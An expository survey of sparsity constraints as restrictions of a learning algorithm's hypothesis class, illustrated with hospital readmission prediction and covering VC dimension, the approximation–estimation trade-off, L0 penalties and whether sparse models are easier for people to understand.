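# Sparsity constraints as a restriction of the hypothesis class: interpretability, generalisation and training methods

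## Background: choosing a model from a class, and the kinds of sparsity

A sparsity constraint limits how many parts of a model may be active. In a regression the parts are coefficients, in a decision tree they are leaves, and in a neural network they are usually the connections between neurons. In learning theory, such a limit is a restriction of the hypothesis class, the set of models from which a learning algorithm picks one. Engineers impose it to save memory and computing time. An older reason, from statistics, is that choosing from a smaller set of models can make learning from little data more reliable. Many people also expect a model with few parts to be readable by a person.

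In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 300 papers and found that work in the late 1980s and 1990s dealt with the generalisation and interpretability of very small networks, whereas much of the research after the revival of neural networks around 2012 aimed at efficiency. They left open whether sparsity makes networks with millions or billions of weights much easier to understand.

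### A prediction task

Hospitals want to know which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. In *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records*, Havranek, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used data from 200,799 inpatient stays at eight hospitals to build models that predict unplanned readmission within 30 days. *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models* reports that most earlier models were logistic regressions on a few clinical variables, and that they often scored below 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The usual proposals for improving on them are to add variables and to use more flexible models, both of which enlarge the set of candidate models.

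Suppose a hospital records 1,000 variables for each patient, such as age, laboratory values and the number of earlier admissions. The list of these values is $x$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the patient is readmitted and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that predicts $y$ from $x$. For example, a linear classifier multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds the results and an offset, and predicts readmission if the total is at least zero. Each choice of coefficients and offset gives one hypothesis, and together these hypotheses form a hypothesis class $H$. Decision trees with at most eight leaves form another hypothesis class.

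*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats the members of $H$ as representations of rules, so two members can make identical predictions but differ in sparsity. If the hospital records body weight in both kilograms and pounds, a linear model can put its whole coefficient on one column or split it across the two. The predictions are the same, but the split version has an extra active part.

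The risk of a hypothesis is its probability of error on a new patient:

$$R(h) = P[h(x) \neq y].$$

Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution from which patients come. The hospital has only $m$ past cases, and the theory assumes that these are independent draws from that same distribution. (Hospital data strain the assumption, since one patient can account for several stays.) The empirical risk is the share of the $m$ cases that the hypothesis gets wrong:

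$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the member of $H$ with the lowest empirical risk. Many algorithms follow the same logic but minimise a smoother measure of misfit, called a loss.

If a rule is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its empirical risk equals its risk on average over possible samples. This can fail when the algorithm uses the same data to choose the rule. For example, a lookup table could store the outcome of every past case and predict "no readmission" for everybody else. Its empirical risk is zero as long as no two identical records had different outcomes. If no new patient's record matches a stored one and 15 in 100 new patients return, its risk is 15%, the same as predicting "no readmission" for every patient. ERM over a class that contains all such tables may well return one of them.

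### Two sources of error

Let $\hat h$ be the model that the algorithm returns and $h^*$ the model in $H$ with the lowest risk. Subtracting and adding $R(h^*)$ splits the risk of the learned model into two terms:

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{R(h^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class. It depends on the class and the data distribution, and part of it would remain under any class because two patients with the same record can have different outcomes. The estimation error is the extra risk from choosing a model using finite data. In a hypothetical example, if the best linear classifier errs on 12% of patients and the one learned from 2,000 cases errs on 17%, the approximation error is 12 percentage points and the estimation error is 5. Ten times as many cases could remove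 most of the estimation error, but reducing the approximation error would require a different class.

The generalisation gap, which is distinct from the estimation error, is the difference between a model's risk and its empirical risk. If the learned classifier errs on 9% of the training cases and 17% of new patients, its gap is 8 percentage points. A hospital can estimate the gap by testing the model on cases kept out of training. The estimation error is harder to estimate because it depends on $h^*$, which is unknown.

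A short argument connects them. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap, in either direction, of any model in $H$ on the sample at hand. Then

$$R(\hat h) \le \hat R(\hat h) + \Delta \le \hat R(h^*) + \Delta \le R(h^*) + 2\Delta.$$

The outer steps use the definition of $\Delta$, and the middle step holds because ERM chose $\hat h$ to minimise empirical risk. So the estimation error is at most $2\Delta$, as Dziugaite and colleagues show. The argument has to cover the whole class, including models that the algorithm would never return, because nobody knows beforehand which model it will choose. The bound therefore depends on the size of the class.

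It also assumes that the algorithm finds the minimum empirical risk. Many algorithms do not, and the gap between the empirical risk they reach and the minimum is called optimisation error.

### Capacity and the VC dimension

The capacity of a class measures how many different patterns its members can fit. For a finite class, the logarithm of the number of members is a suitable measure. The class of linear classifiers is infinite, so learning theory instead uses the number of ways its members can label a set of patients. There are $2^m$ ways to assign the labels 0 and 1 to $m$ patients. A class shatters those patients if each assignment is the output of some model in the class. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

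A simple example is the class of one-variable rules of the form "predict readmission if age is at least $a$", which has VC dimension 1. The class shatters one point, because a patient aged 70 gets the label 1 when $a$ is 60 and the label 0 when $a$ is 80. It cannot shatter two points. For patients aged 50 and 70, three of the four labellings are possible, but no threshold gives 1 to the younger patient and 0 to the older, and the same is true for any two ages.

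To have a VC dimension of at least n, a class needs to shatter only one set of n points, not every such set. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with circles in the plane that label the points inside them 1 and all others 0. Circles shatter the corners of an equilateral triangle but not three points on a line, since no circle contains the two outer points without the middle one. They shatter no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

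The VC dimension of linear classifiers with an offset on $d$ variables is $d+1$, or 1,001 for the readmission task. A set of 1,001 patients proves the lower bound. One patient has all variables equal to zero, and each of the other 1,000 has a different single variable equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. The sign of a small offset determines the label of the all-zero patient, and the sign of each coefficient, chosen larger in magnitude than the offset, determines the label of one other patient independently of the rest. A linear classifier could therefore reach zero empirical risk on these patients even if their outcomes were random, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that it had learned anything.

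For classification into two labels, a class has finite VC dimension exactly when large samples make the worst gap $\Delta$ small whatever the distribution, and exactly when ERM is guaranteed a small estimation error. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents this equivalence as the central result of the field, and describes classes with finite VC dimension as "sparse" or simple. This use of "sparse" refers to the capacity of a class, whereas a "sparse model" is a single model with few active parts. If ERM searches all linear classifiers on 1,000 variables and returns one that uses five, a guarantee based on VC dimension still depends on the full class's VC dimension of 1,001.

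### Counting nonzeros

For a vector of coefficients $w$, the support is the set of positions at which $w$ is nonzero, and the L0 norm is the size of the support:

$$\operatorname{supp}(w) = \{j : w_j \neq 0\}, \qquad \|w\|_0 = |\operatorname{supp}(w)|.$$

The vector $(0,\ 2.1,\ 0,\ 0,\ -0.4)$ has support $\{2, 5\}$ and L0 norm 2. The L0 norm is not a true norm, because doubling a vector should double its norm but leaves the number of nonzero entries unchanged. It also does not depend on the size of those entries, so a model with five large coefficients and 995 tiny nonzero ones has an L0 norm of 1,000.

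A sparsity level $k$ restricts the class to linear models with at most $k$ nonzero weights, $\|w\|_0 \le k$. It does not fix the support, so the algorithm chooses which $k$ variables to use after seeing the data. If the algorithm uses the data to select five variables, describing the class as "linear models on those five" understates how much it searched.

### What can be sparse

In a plain linear model, the number of inputs used equals the number of nonzero coefficients. The two numbers can differ once the model contains derived terms. For example, a regression on age, age squared and age times blood pressure has three coefficients but only two inputs. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests and gives its prediction at a leaf, so the natural count is the number of leaves. A tree with eight leaves has seven tests and therefore uses at most seven variables. However, a tree that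 uses few variables can still have many leaves, because it can split on age alone fifty times.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every patient, while the activations vary from patient to patient. A first layer of 100 neurons with the 1,000 hospital variables as inputs has 100,000 weights. Setting one of these weights to zero cuts one connection, while removing a neuron removes all 1,000 of its incoming weights and its outgoing ones.

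Hoefler and colleagues distinguish "model" sparsity, where the pattern of zeros is the same for all inputs, from "ephemeral" sparsity, where the pattern depends on the input. ReLU produces ephemeral sparsity as a side effect, because it outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Designers can also force this sparsity, for instance by keeping only the ten largest activations in a layer.

| Limit on | Example in the readmission task | Effect |
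| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | at most 5 of the 1,000 variables | fixes a subset of models in advance |
| Coefficients | at most 5 nonzero terms | fixes a subset of models in advance |
| Leaves of a tree | at most 8 | fixes a subset of models in advance |
| Weights of a network | at most 1,000 of the 100,000 | fixes a subset of models in advance |
| Activations | at most 10 of 100 neurons per patient | limits activity patient by patient |

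Activation sparsity differs from the other kinds because it does not reduce the number of free parameters. A rule that keeps only ten activations changes what a network computes, so the class is not quite the same, but all 100,000 weights remain free and every neuron may be active for some patients. Activation sparsity therefore does not strengthen an argument based on counting free parameters. Trees have a little of both kinds of sparsity, because the limit on leaves restricts the class and the tree uses only the questions along a single path for any one patient.

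A network can have both sparse weights and sparse activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with as few as about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations nonzero. They distinguish these from mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their blocks of weights. Practitioners often call those models sparse too, but almost all their weights are nonzero. Even with only 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, a network of ten billion weights still has ten million connections.

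### Hard limit or penalty

There are two common ways to ask for few nonzeros. Writing $f(w)$ for the loss on the training data, a hard limit leads to the problem

$$\min_w f(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le k,$$

and a penalty leads to

$$\min_w f(w) + \lambda \|w\|_0,$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is the price of each nonzero coefficient. It is tempting to treat $k$ and $\lambda$ as two dials for the same thing. Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues (2021), in *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization*, prove that they are not.

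One direction does hold. Suppose $w^*$ solves the penalised problem and has $k$ nonzeros. Any rival with at most $k$ nonzeros pays no more in penalty, so if it also had a lower loss it would have beaten $w^*$. Hence $w^*$ is also the best model under the hard limit $k$. The reverse fails, and their counterexample needs only two coefficients, with the loss

$$f(w) = (w_2 - 1)^2 + (w_1 + 2w_2)^2.$$

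With no nonzero coefficients the loss is 1. With one, the best choice is $w = (0, 1/5)$, and the loss is 0.8. With two, $w = (-2, 1)$ brings it to 0. Adding the penalty gives these totals:

| Nonzeros | Best loss | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

No value of $\lambda$ selects the model with one nonzero coefficient, because it beats the empty model only when $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and the full model only when $\lambda$ is above 0.8. The first coefficient alone improves the fit only a little, while adding the second improves it a lot, so any penalty low enough to justify the first also justifies the second. Variables that are informative mainly in combination would produce this pattern in hospital data, and an analyst who tried every value of $\lambda$ would then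 never see the best model of some sizes. Tillmann and colleagues suggest that part of the confusion comes from a popular substitute that replaces the count with the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With that substitute, the limited and penalised versions do match at the right settings.

A third formulation minimises the number of nonzeros while keeping the loss below a tolerance. *On optimal solutions of the constrained $\ell_0$ regularization and its penalty problem* (Zhang and Li, 2016) calls this formulation "constrained", so the word can refer to a limit on either the loss or the number of nonzeros. The paper shows that the set of best penalised models changes at only finitely many values of the penalty strength. With noisy data, the penalised problem with the usual squared-error loss may share no solution with the tolerance problem at any penalty strength.

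A hard limit of five restricts the class to linear models with at most five nonzero coefficients, so this bound on the final model is known before training, whatever the data. A penalty leaves every linear model in the class and changes how the algorithm ranks them, so the number of variables in the final model depends on the sample.

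## Interpretability as a restriction on the class

Limiting the number of nonzero coefficients is only one way to decide which models are interpretable, and researchers disagree about which rule to use. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore leave interpretability undefined. They assume that, for a given task and audience, someone can judge whether each model in the class $H$ is interpretable, and they call the interpretable subset $H_I$. Enforcing interpretability then means running ERM over $H_I$ instead of $H$, and its statistical effect is the difference in risk between the two resulting models.

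The judgement can take many forms. If $H$ consists of decision trees, $H_I$ might contain the trees with at most eight leaves. If $H$ consists of neural networks of various depths, $H_I$ might contain those without a hidden layer, which are linear classifiers. For image classifiers, software can highlight the regions of a picture that most influence the output, and $H_I$ could be the networks whose highlighted regions a panel of people would find sensible. The theory only requires that this subset exists, even though nobody could write down a formula for it.

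### What people judge, and when

Members of $H$ are representations of rules, so a restriction can remove members without removing any rule. If the hospital forbids linear models that split a coefficient between body weight in kilograms and in pounds, every set of predictions that was available before is still available. The approximation error stays the same, and so does the VC dimension, which depends only on how the models label patients. Accuracy is at stake only if $H_I$ excludes every representation of the best rules. (Computing time is a separate matter, because a short logical formula can be much harder to find than a longer one that makes the same predictions.)

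The judgement must not depend on the training sample. Suppose the hospital looks at its data and then declares the lookup table of its past cases the only interpretable model. The table has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 15%. $H_I$ now has one member and a VC dimension of zero, so a bound based on its capacity would wrongly give a very small generalisation gap. The bound applies only if the hospital chose that model before drawing the sample. The judgement may still use the data distribution, if known, or a separate set of patients.

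### What follows from being a subset

Write $R^*(H)$ for the lowest risk of any model in $H$. Every member of $H_I$ is also in $H$, so

$$R^*(H) \le R^*(H_I).$$

The restriction can raise the approximation error but cannot lower it. Likewise, ERM over $H_I$ never fits the training data better than ERM over $H$.

The other facts favour the restricted class. Let $\Delta$ and $\Delta_I$ be the largest gaps between risk and empirical risk in $H$ and $H_I$. A maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole, so $\Delta_I \le \Delta$. The VC dimension cannot rise either. If $H_I$ shatters $d$ patients, the models that produce all $2^d$ labellings also belong to $H$, so $H$ shatters the same patients. Finally, the bound of twice the largest gap also applies to the model $\hat h_I$ that ERM picks from $H_I$:

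$$R(\hat h_I) - R^*(H_I) \le 2\Delta_I \le 2\Delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $m$ cases, $\Delta_I$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_I) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

These results concern an upper bound on the estimation error, and the estimation error itself can rise when the class shrinks. As an invented example, let $H$ contain three rules with risks of 0%, 30% and 35%. On a sample of 100 patients, the perfect rule makes no mistakes and the others almost certainly make some, so ERM picks the perfect rule and the estimation error is zero. Suppose that the perfect rule is unreadable, so $H_I$ contains only the other two. Their risks are close enough that, if their errors are independent, the worse rule has the lower empirical risk in about one sample in five, and ERM then has an estimation error of 5 percentage points.

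None of these derivations depends on the models in $H_I$ being understandable. A randomly chosen subset of the same capacity would have the same bound. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that a class with a few highly complicated members still has small capacity. Conversely, the rules "predict readmission if $\sin(\alpha x)$ is positive", where $x$ is a single measurement, have only one parameter, $\alpha$, but form a class of infinite VC dimension. Dziugaite and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their results are not really about interpretability, and answer that whatever holds for every constraint also holds for this one. That is correct, but it means that any statistical benefit comes from the small number of patterns that $H_I$ can fit, and readable models provide it only when they form a class of small capacity.

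### When the restricted class predicts better

Subtracting the two risks gives

$$R(\hat h_I) - R(\hat h) = \underbrace{R^*(H_I) - R^*(H)}_{\text{rise in approximation error}} - \underbrace{\big(\text{estimation error in } H - \text{estimation error in } H_I\big)}_{\text{fall in estimation error}}.$$

The restriction pays off if the second difference is larger than the first. Here is a case with invented numbers. The approximation error is 0.10 for $H$ and 0.12 for $H_I$, and on the hospital's present sample the estimation errors are 0.05 and 0.01. If estimation error falls with the square root of the sample size, more data change the risks as follows:

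| Sample size | Risk with $H$ | Risk with $H_I$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| present sample | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.150 | 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.130 |
| 4 times as many cases | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 | 0.12 + 0.005 = 0.125 |
| 100 times as many cases | 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105 | 0.12 + 0.001 = 0.121 |

The interpretable model is better on the current sample, equal with four times the data and worse with more than that. Two hospitals could therefore run the same comparison with the same classes and reach opposite conclusions because one has more records.

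Dziugaite and colleagues use this decomposition to explain why some published work reports that interpretability reduces accuracy while other work finds no loss or even a gain. If the sample is far larger than the VC dimension of $H$, the estimation error is small and the restriction can reduce it only slightly. The interpretable model then does about as well if the approximation error barely rises, and worse if it rises a lot. With a moderate sample, all three outcomes are possible, depending on the data distribution as well as on the classes. A class with a large or even infinite VC dimension can have a small effective capacity on the patients seen in practice, so the restriction again can reduce the estimation error only slightly.

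An analyst cannot observe the approximation error, but can make a similar comparison with the empirical risk and the generalisation gap. The restriction usually raises the empirical risk, but it still lowers the risk if the gap narrows by more than that. For example, if the error on the training cases rises from 9% to 12% while the gap falls from 8 to 2 percentage points, the risk falls from 17% to 14%.

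The theory bounds the estimation error but gives no general bound on the approximation error, which depends on the domain. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes that someone who cared only about the estimation bound would choose a class containing a single classifier, which leaves nothing to learn. Deciding how far to restrict a class therefore takes knowledge of the domain, such as a reason to expect that five variables carry most of the information about readmission.

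### The exception for nearly perfect classes

The square-root law is a worst case. When a class contains a model with almost no risk, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to capacity divided by $m$, which is much faster. Dziugaite and colleagues observe that a restriction can forfeit this fast rate. If the approximation error of $H$ is close to zero but that of $H_I$ is not, the loss of the fast rate may outweigh the fall in capacity. (Their sentence names $H_I$ twice by misprint. The near-zero approximation error belongs to $H$.)

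Suppose that the capacities are 100 for $H$ and 10 for $H_I$, and that there are 10,000 cases. Ignoring constants, the two rates are

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.01 \quad \text{for } H, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{10}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.032 \quad \text{for } H_I.$$

The restricted class has a tenth of the capacity and three times the bound.

The switch between the two rates is gradual. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give a bound for ERM that depends on $\tau$, the lowest risk in the class. For a class of VC dimension $d$, and leaving out constants and the terms in $\delta$, the estimation error is at most about

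$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, d \ln(1/\tau)}{m}} + \frac{d \ln(m/d)}{m}.$$

When $\tau$ is zero, the first term vanishes, leaving the fast rate. The logarithms affect the example. If $\tau$ is 0 for $H$ and 0.12 for $H_I$, the formula gives 0.046 for $H$ and 0.023 for $H_I$ with 10,000 cases, so the exception disappears. With a million cases it gives 0.0009 and 0.0017, so the exception returns. At both sample sizes $H_I$ also has an approximation error of 0.12, so the larger class has much lower total risk.

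Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, for some classes and distributions, any algorithm that must return a member of the class has an estimation error larger than necessary by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}$, which is roughly 2 when the best risk $\tau$ is 1%. They avoid this factor, except when $\tau$ is very small, with an algorithm that combines several classifiers and may return one outside the class. A hospital that insists on a model from $H_I$ cannot use this algorithm, because a combination of readable models is not always readable.

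### Penalties and description length

In practice, many researchers ask for interpretability through the training objective. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the typical problem as

$$\min_{h \in H}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \text{loss}(h, z_i) + C \cdot \text{penalty}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{constraint}(h),$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th case, the penalty and the constraint express what makes a model readable in the domain, and $C$ sets the price of the penalty. The hard constraint defines an $H_I$, but the facts about subsets do not apply directly to the penalty, which excludes no model. An analyst can choose $C$ by testing several values on held-out cases, or can set it to match how much accuracy the users would give up.

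Structural risk minimisation, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* defends, derives the penalty from the theory instead. The analyst fixes a sequence of classes in advance, such as linear models with at most one, two or three nonzero coefficients, and gives each class $H_n$ a weight $w(n)$, with the weights summing to at most 1. The algorithm then minimises the empirical risk plus a constant times

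$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_n) + \ln(1/w(n)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

We can now use the data to choose the sparsity level without invalidating the guarantee, because the bound covers all the classes at once. But this penalty measures the risk of overfitting, and it falls as $m$ grows. A model with 40 terms does not become easier for a doctor to read when the hospital collects more records, so there is no reason to expect the best $C$ in Rudin's problem to match this penalty.

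Rudin and colleagues also warn against equating interpretability with sparsity. Sparsity is usually part of the definition for tables of meaningful variables, but a photograph classifier that used only a few pixels would hardly be understandable. They accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but deny that there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Part of their argument goes beyond comparing $H$ with $H_I$. An analyst who can read a model may notice that a variable is miscoded, correct it and train again. This changes both the data and the class, so the new interpretable model may beat the old unrestricted one, even though restricting $H$ to $H_I$ could not reduce the approximation error if the data and $H$ stayed fixed.

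Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, replaces the human judgement with a formula. The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(g)$, which counts the bits in the most compact computer program for a function $g$. The interpretability class is

$$\mathcal I_k = \{g : K(g) \le k\}.$$

There are $2^i$ programs of length $i$, so there are at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k = 2^{k+1} - 1$ programs of length up to $k$. The class has no more members than this, so limiting description length to $k$ keeps its capacity, measured as the logarithm of its size, below $k+1$ bits.

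The definition has some drawbacks as an account of what people can understand. Nobody can compute $K(g)$ in general. It also depends only on the function, not on how the function is represented, so a complicated network and a simple rule that make the same predictions have the same complexity. And a very short program can generate a table of seemingly random outputs that no reader could follow.

Rao proves that any explanation shorter than the original model by more than a fixed constant must disagree with it on at least one input. If the two agreed everywhere, the shorter program would also compute the original model, whose complexity would then be lower than assumed. The theorem does not show that simplification reduces accuracy, because the simpler model may disagree on a patient whom the original got wrong, or on a combination of values that no patient has.

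### Graded judgements and different audiences

A yes-or-no judgement puts a tree with eight leaves in $H_I$ and a tree with nine outside it. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, generalise the model of Dziugaite and colleagues by giving each classifier a complexity, namely the depth of a decision tree. They fix a set of simple tests for the tree to use and ask how deep it must be to approximate a given target rule. One might expect a continuum, with some rules needing slightly deeper trees for each gain in accuracy and others much deeper ones. They prove that, for sets of tests with finite VC dimension, only three cases exist:

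- For some distribution, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the target.
- Trees get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no function of the accuracy alone bounds the depth they need.
- A single constant depth suffices for every distribution and every accuracy.

Their example is a rule that labels points inside a ball 1 and all others 0. If every test uses the same single coordinate, the tree cannot distinguish points that differ only in the other coordinates, so it fails. If the tests can be arbitrary flat cuts, trees can approximate the rule as closely as desired, but they are expected to grow as the data concentrate near the ball's surface. If no data lie within some margin just outside the surface, a polytope with a fixed number of faces separates the two groups perfectly, and a tree of constant depth can represent it. The theorem covers only whether good trees exist, not how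 to find one or how many cases that would take, and a tree of that constant depth may be far too deep for anyone to read.

Whether a model is interpretable also depends on the audience. Let $H_A$ be the models that a hospital's statisticians can read and $H_B$ those that its nurses can read. A model for both groups must lie in $H_A \cap H_B$, whose approximation error is at least as high as that of either set. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) includes the audience in the definition by minimising the loss subject to the model being interpretable to a particular user. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, the model must use each concept as the user does, base its predictions only on those concepts, and combine them in ways the user can follow.

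They acknowledge that these requirements discard information, and propose to recover it with a residual, a second component that can use the rest of the input. They train the concept-based part as if the residual were absent, so a user can switch the residual off and get the interpretable model back. They tested this on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts. The model restricted to concepts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) more than ten times that of an ordinary model, and adding a residual closed most of the gap. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. A simpler reading is that the residual relaxes the restriction. The combined model makes predictions that the concepts alone cannot produce, and whether it belongs in $H_I$ depends on whether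 the user accepts a component that nobody has explained.

### Explaining single predictions

A patient may want to know the reason for only one prediction. Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case out, since they judge whole models. Explaining one prediction is easier than explaining the whole model. Rao compares the best explanation of a given length for the whole model with the best explanation of that length for each patient's neighbourhood. The local explanations have on average no larger worst-case error, because the global explanation is itself a candidate in every neighbourhood. But each neighbourhood may need a different explanation, and Bressan and colleagues point out that explaining the whole model this way could mean joining infinitely many local explanations.

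Explanations of single predictions can still define a restricted class. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, start from prior knowledge of how a model should behave, for instance that predicted risk should never fall as the number of earlier admissions rises. They check this on $k$ inputs that need no outcome labels, and the restricted class $H_\tau$ contains the models whose average violation over all inputs is at most $\tau$. For the model $\hat h$ with the lowest empirical risk among those that pass the check, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

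$$R(\hat h) \le R^*(H_{\tau - \varepsilon_k}) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_m(H_{\tau + \varepsilon_k}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ accounts for checking only $k$ inputs, and $\mathrm{Rad}_m$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity based on how well a class can match random labels. A strict constraint lowers the second term but can raise the first, because the best model may violate the constraint.

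In one of their examples, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the coefficient vector of a linear model must lie within an angle $\tau$ of a reference direction. With 1,000 variables and an angle of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, their formula cuts the bound on Rademacher complexity to a tenth. Achieving the same reduction without the constraint would take 100 times as many labelled cases. The smaller bound is useful only if the reference direction is nearly right. The constraint also does little to make the model easier to understand, since all 1,000 coefficients may still be nonzero.

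### Subsets chosen after seeing the data

In practice, the requirement people break most often is to fix $H_I$ in advance. A doctor may find a coefficient in a fitted model implausible and ask for another model, or an analyst may use the sample to pick five variables and then consider only models on those five. The inequality $\Delta_I \le \Delta$ still holds, because it is true for any subset of the class on any sample. But the analyst can no longer use the smaller capacity of $H_I$ to bound $\Delta_I$, which was the main statistical reason for restricting the class.

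*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) studies learning in two stages, where the sample $S$ first determines a set $H_S$ and the algorithm then picks a model from it. A crude approach is to apply the usual bounds to the union of the sets that all possible samples could produce. For the analyst who picks five variables, that union can be as large as the class of all linear models with at most five nonzero coefficients out of 1,000. In other cases, the union may be so rich that the bound is uninformative.

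Their finer remedy is stability. A family of sets is $\beta$-stable if, whenever one case in the sample changes, each model in the old set has a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ on every possible case. One of their bounds contains the term

$$(1 + 2\beta m)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which shrinks at the usual rate if $\beta$ is about $1/m$ and does not shrink at all if $\beta$ is about $1/\sqrt m$. Variable selection can easily fail this test. When two laboratory values are almost equally predictive, replacing one patient can swap one for the other, and a model that used the first may have no close counterpart among models that use the second. Dziugaite and colleagues left it as an open problem whether common ways of judging interpretability could be made stable. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) offers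 a family of bounds with stability of a single learned model at one end and a fixed class at the other, but these too require the sets to be stable.

A hospital that only wants to know how good the final model is can avoid the problem by setting aside cases that neither the algorithm nor the doctors see until the model is final. The accuracy of the error estimate then doesn't depend on the capacity of the class or on how the hospital arrived at the model. With 2,000 such cases, the measured error is within about 3 percentage points of the risk with 95% probability.

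## Whether sparser models are easier for people to understand

A hospital that wants a readable model has to decide which models belong in $H_I$, and the most common rule is to keep the small ones. This rule is easy to apply because a computer can count coefficients or leaves. But it assumes that small models are the ones people understand, and experiments testing that assumption have had different results for different tasks.

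### The case for small models

The main argument for sparsity is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they cannot follow how a thousand parts combine. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with five nonzero coefficients takes five multiplications and a sum, which a nurse could do on paper, while one with 1,000 would take hours.

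The size at which a model becomes too hard to follow is subjective, but Lipton argues that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. No family of models is therefore interpretable by nature. A deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Because a tree uses only one path per patient, a tree with 1,024 leaves may need only ten questions for any one prediction. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) count the operations a computer performs to reach a prediction. In their example, a single tree takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. Limiting the number of leaves controls how much there is to read, but only loosely limits the work needed for a single prediction.

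### What the number of parts leaves out

A model with few inputs can still be hard to understand if the inputs themselves are. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and notes that models with heavily engineered or anonymous features fail this test. He adds that linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. A tight limit on the number of inputs may make this worse, since it gives modellers a reason to pack more information into each one. For example, a five-variable readmission model could include a "frailty index" that another program computes from 200 laboratory values, and the index would count as one input, just like age.

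Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of how understandable people find the features in two datasets, then selected features for both understandability and accuracy (*Improving Explanations*). A later user study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg et al., 2026), reports some measurable changes in the quality of the resulting explanations and recommends interviews to find out how specialised terms affect readers.

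Sparse models can also mislead readers when inputs are correlated. Replacing a single patient in the training data can swap one laboratory value for a similar one, and a reader may wrongly take the dropped value to be irrelevant. In a tree, such a swap near the root can also change most of the splits below it.

The choice of inputs can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Here is a version with invented numbers, for 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people:

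| | Vaccinated | Flu risk if vaccinated | Flu risk if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | 200 | 2% | 4% |
| Older | 800 | 8% | 12% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 6.8% | 5.6% |

Vaccination lowers the risk in both age groups, but a model that uses vaccination without age gives it a positive coefficient, because most vaccinated people are old. If the model can use only one variable, the best choice is age, and the model doesn't show that vaccination matters. Both models are easy to compute by hand and predict as well as their inputs allow, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusions about vaccination from their coefficients.

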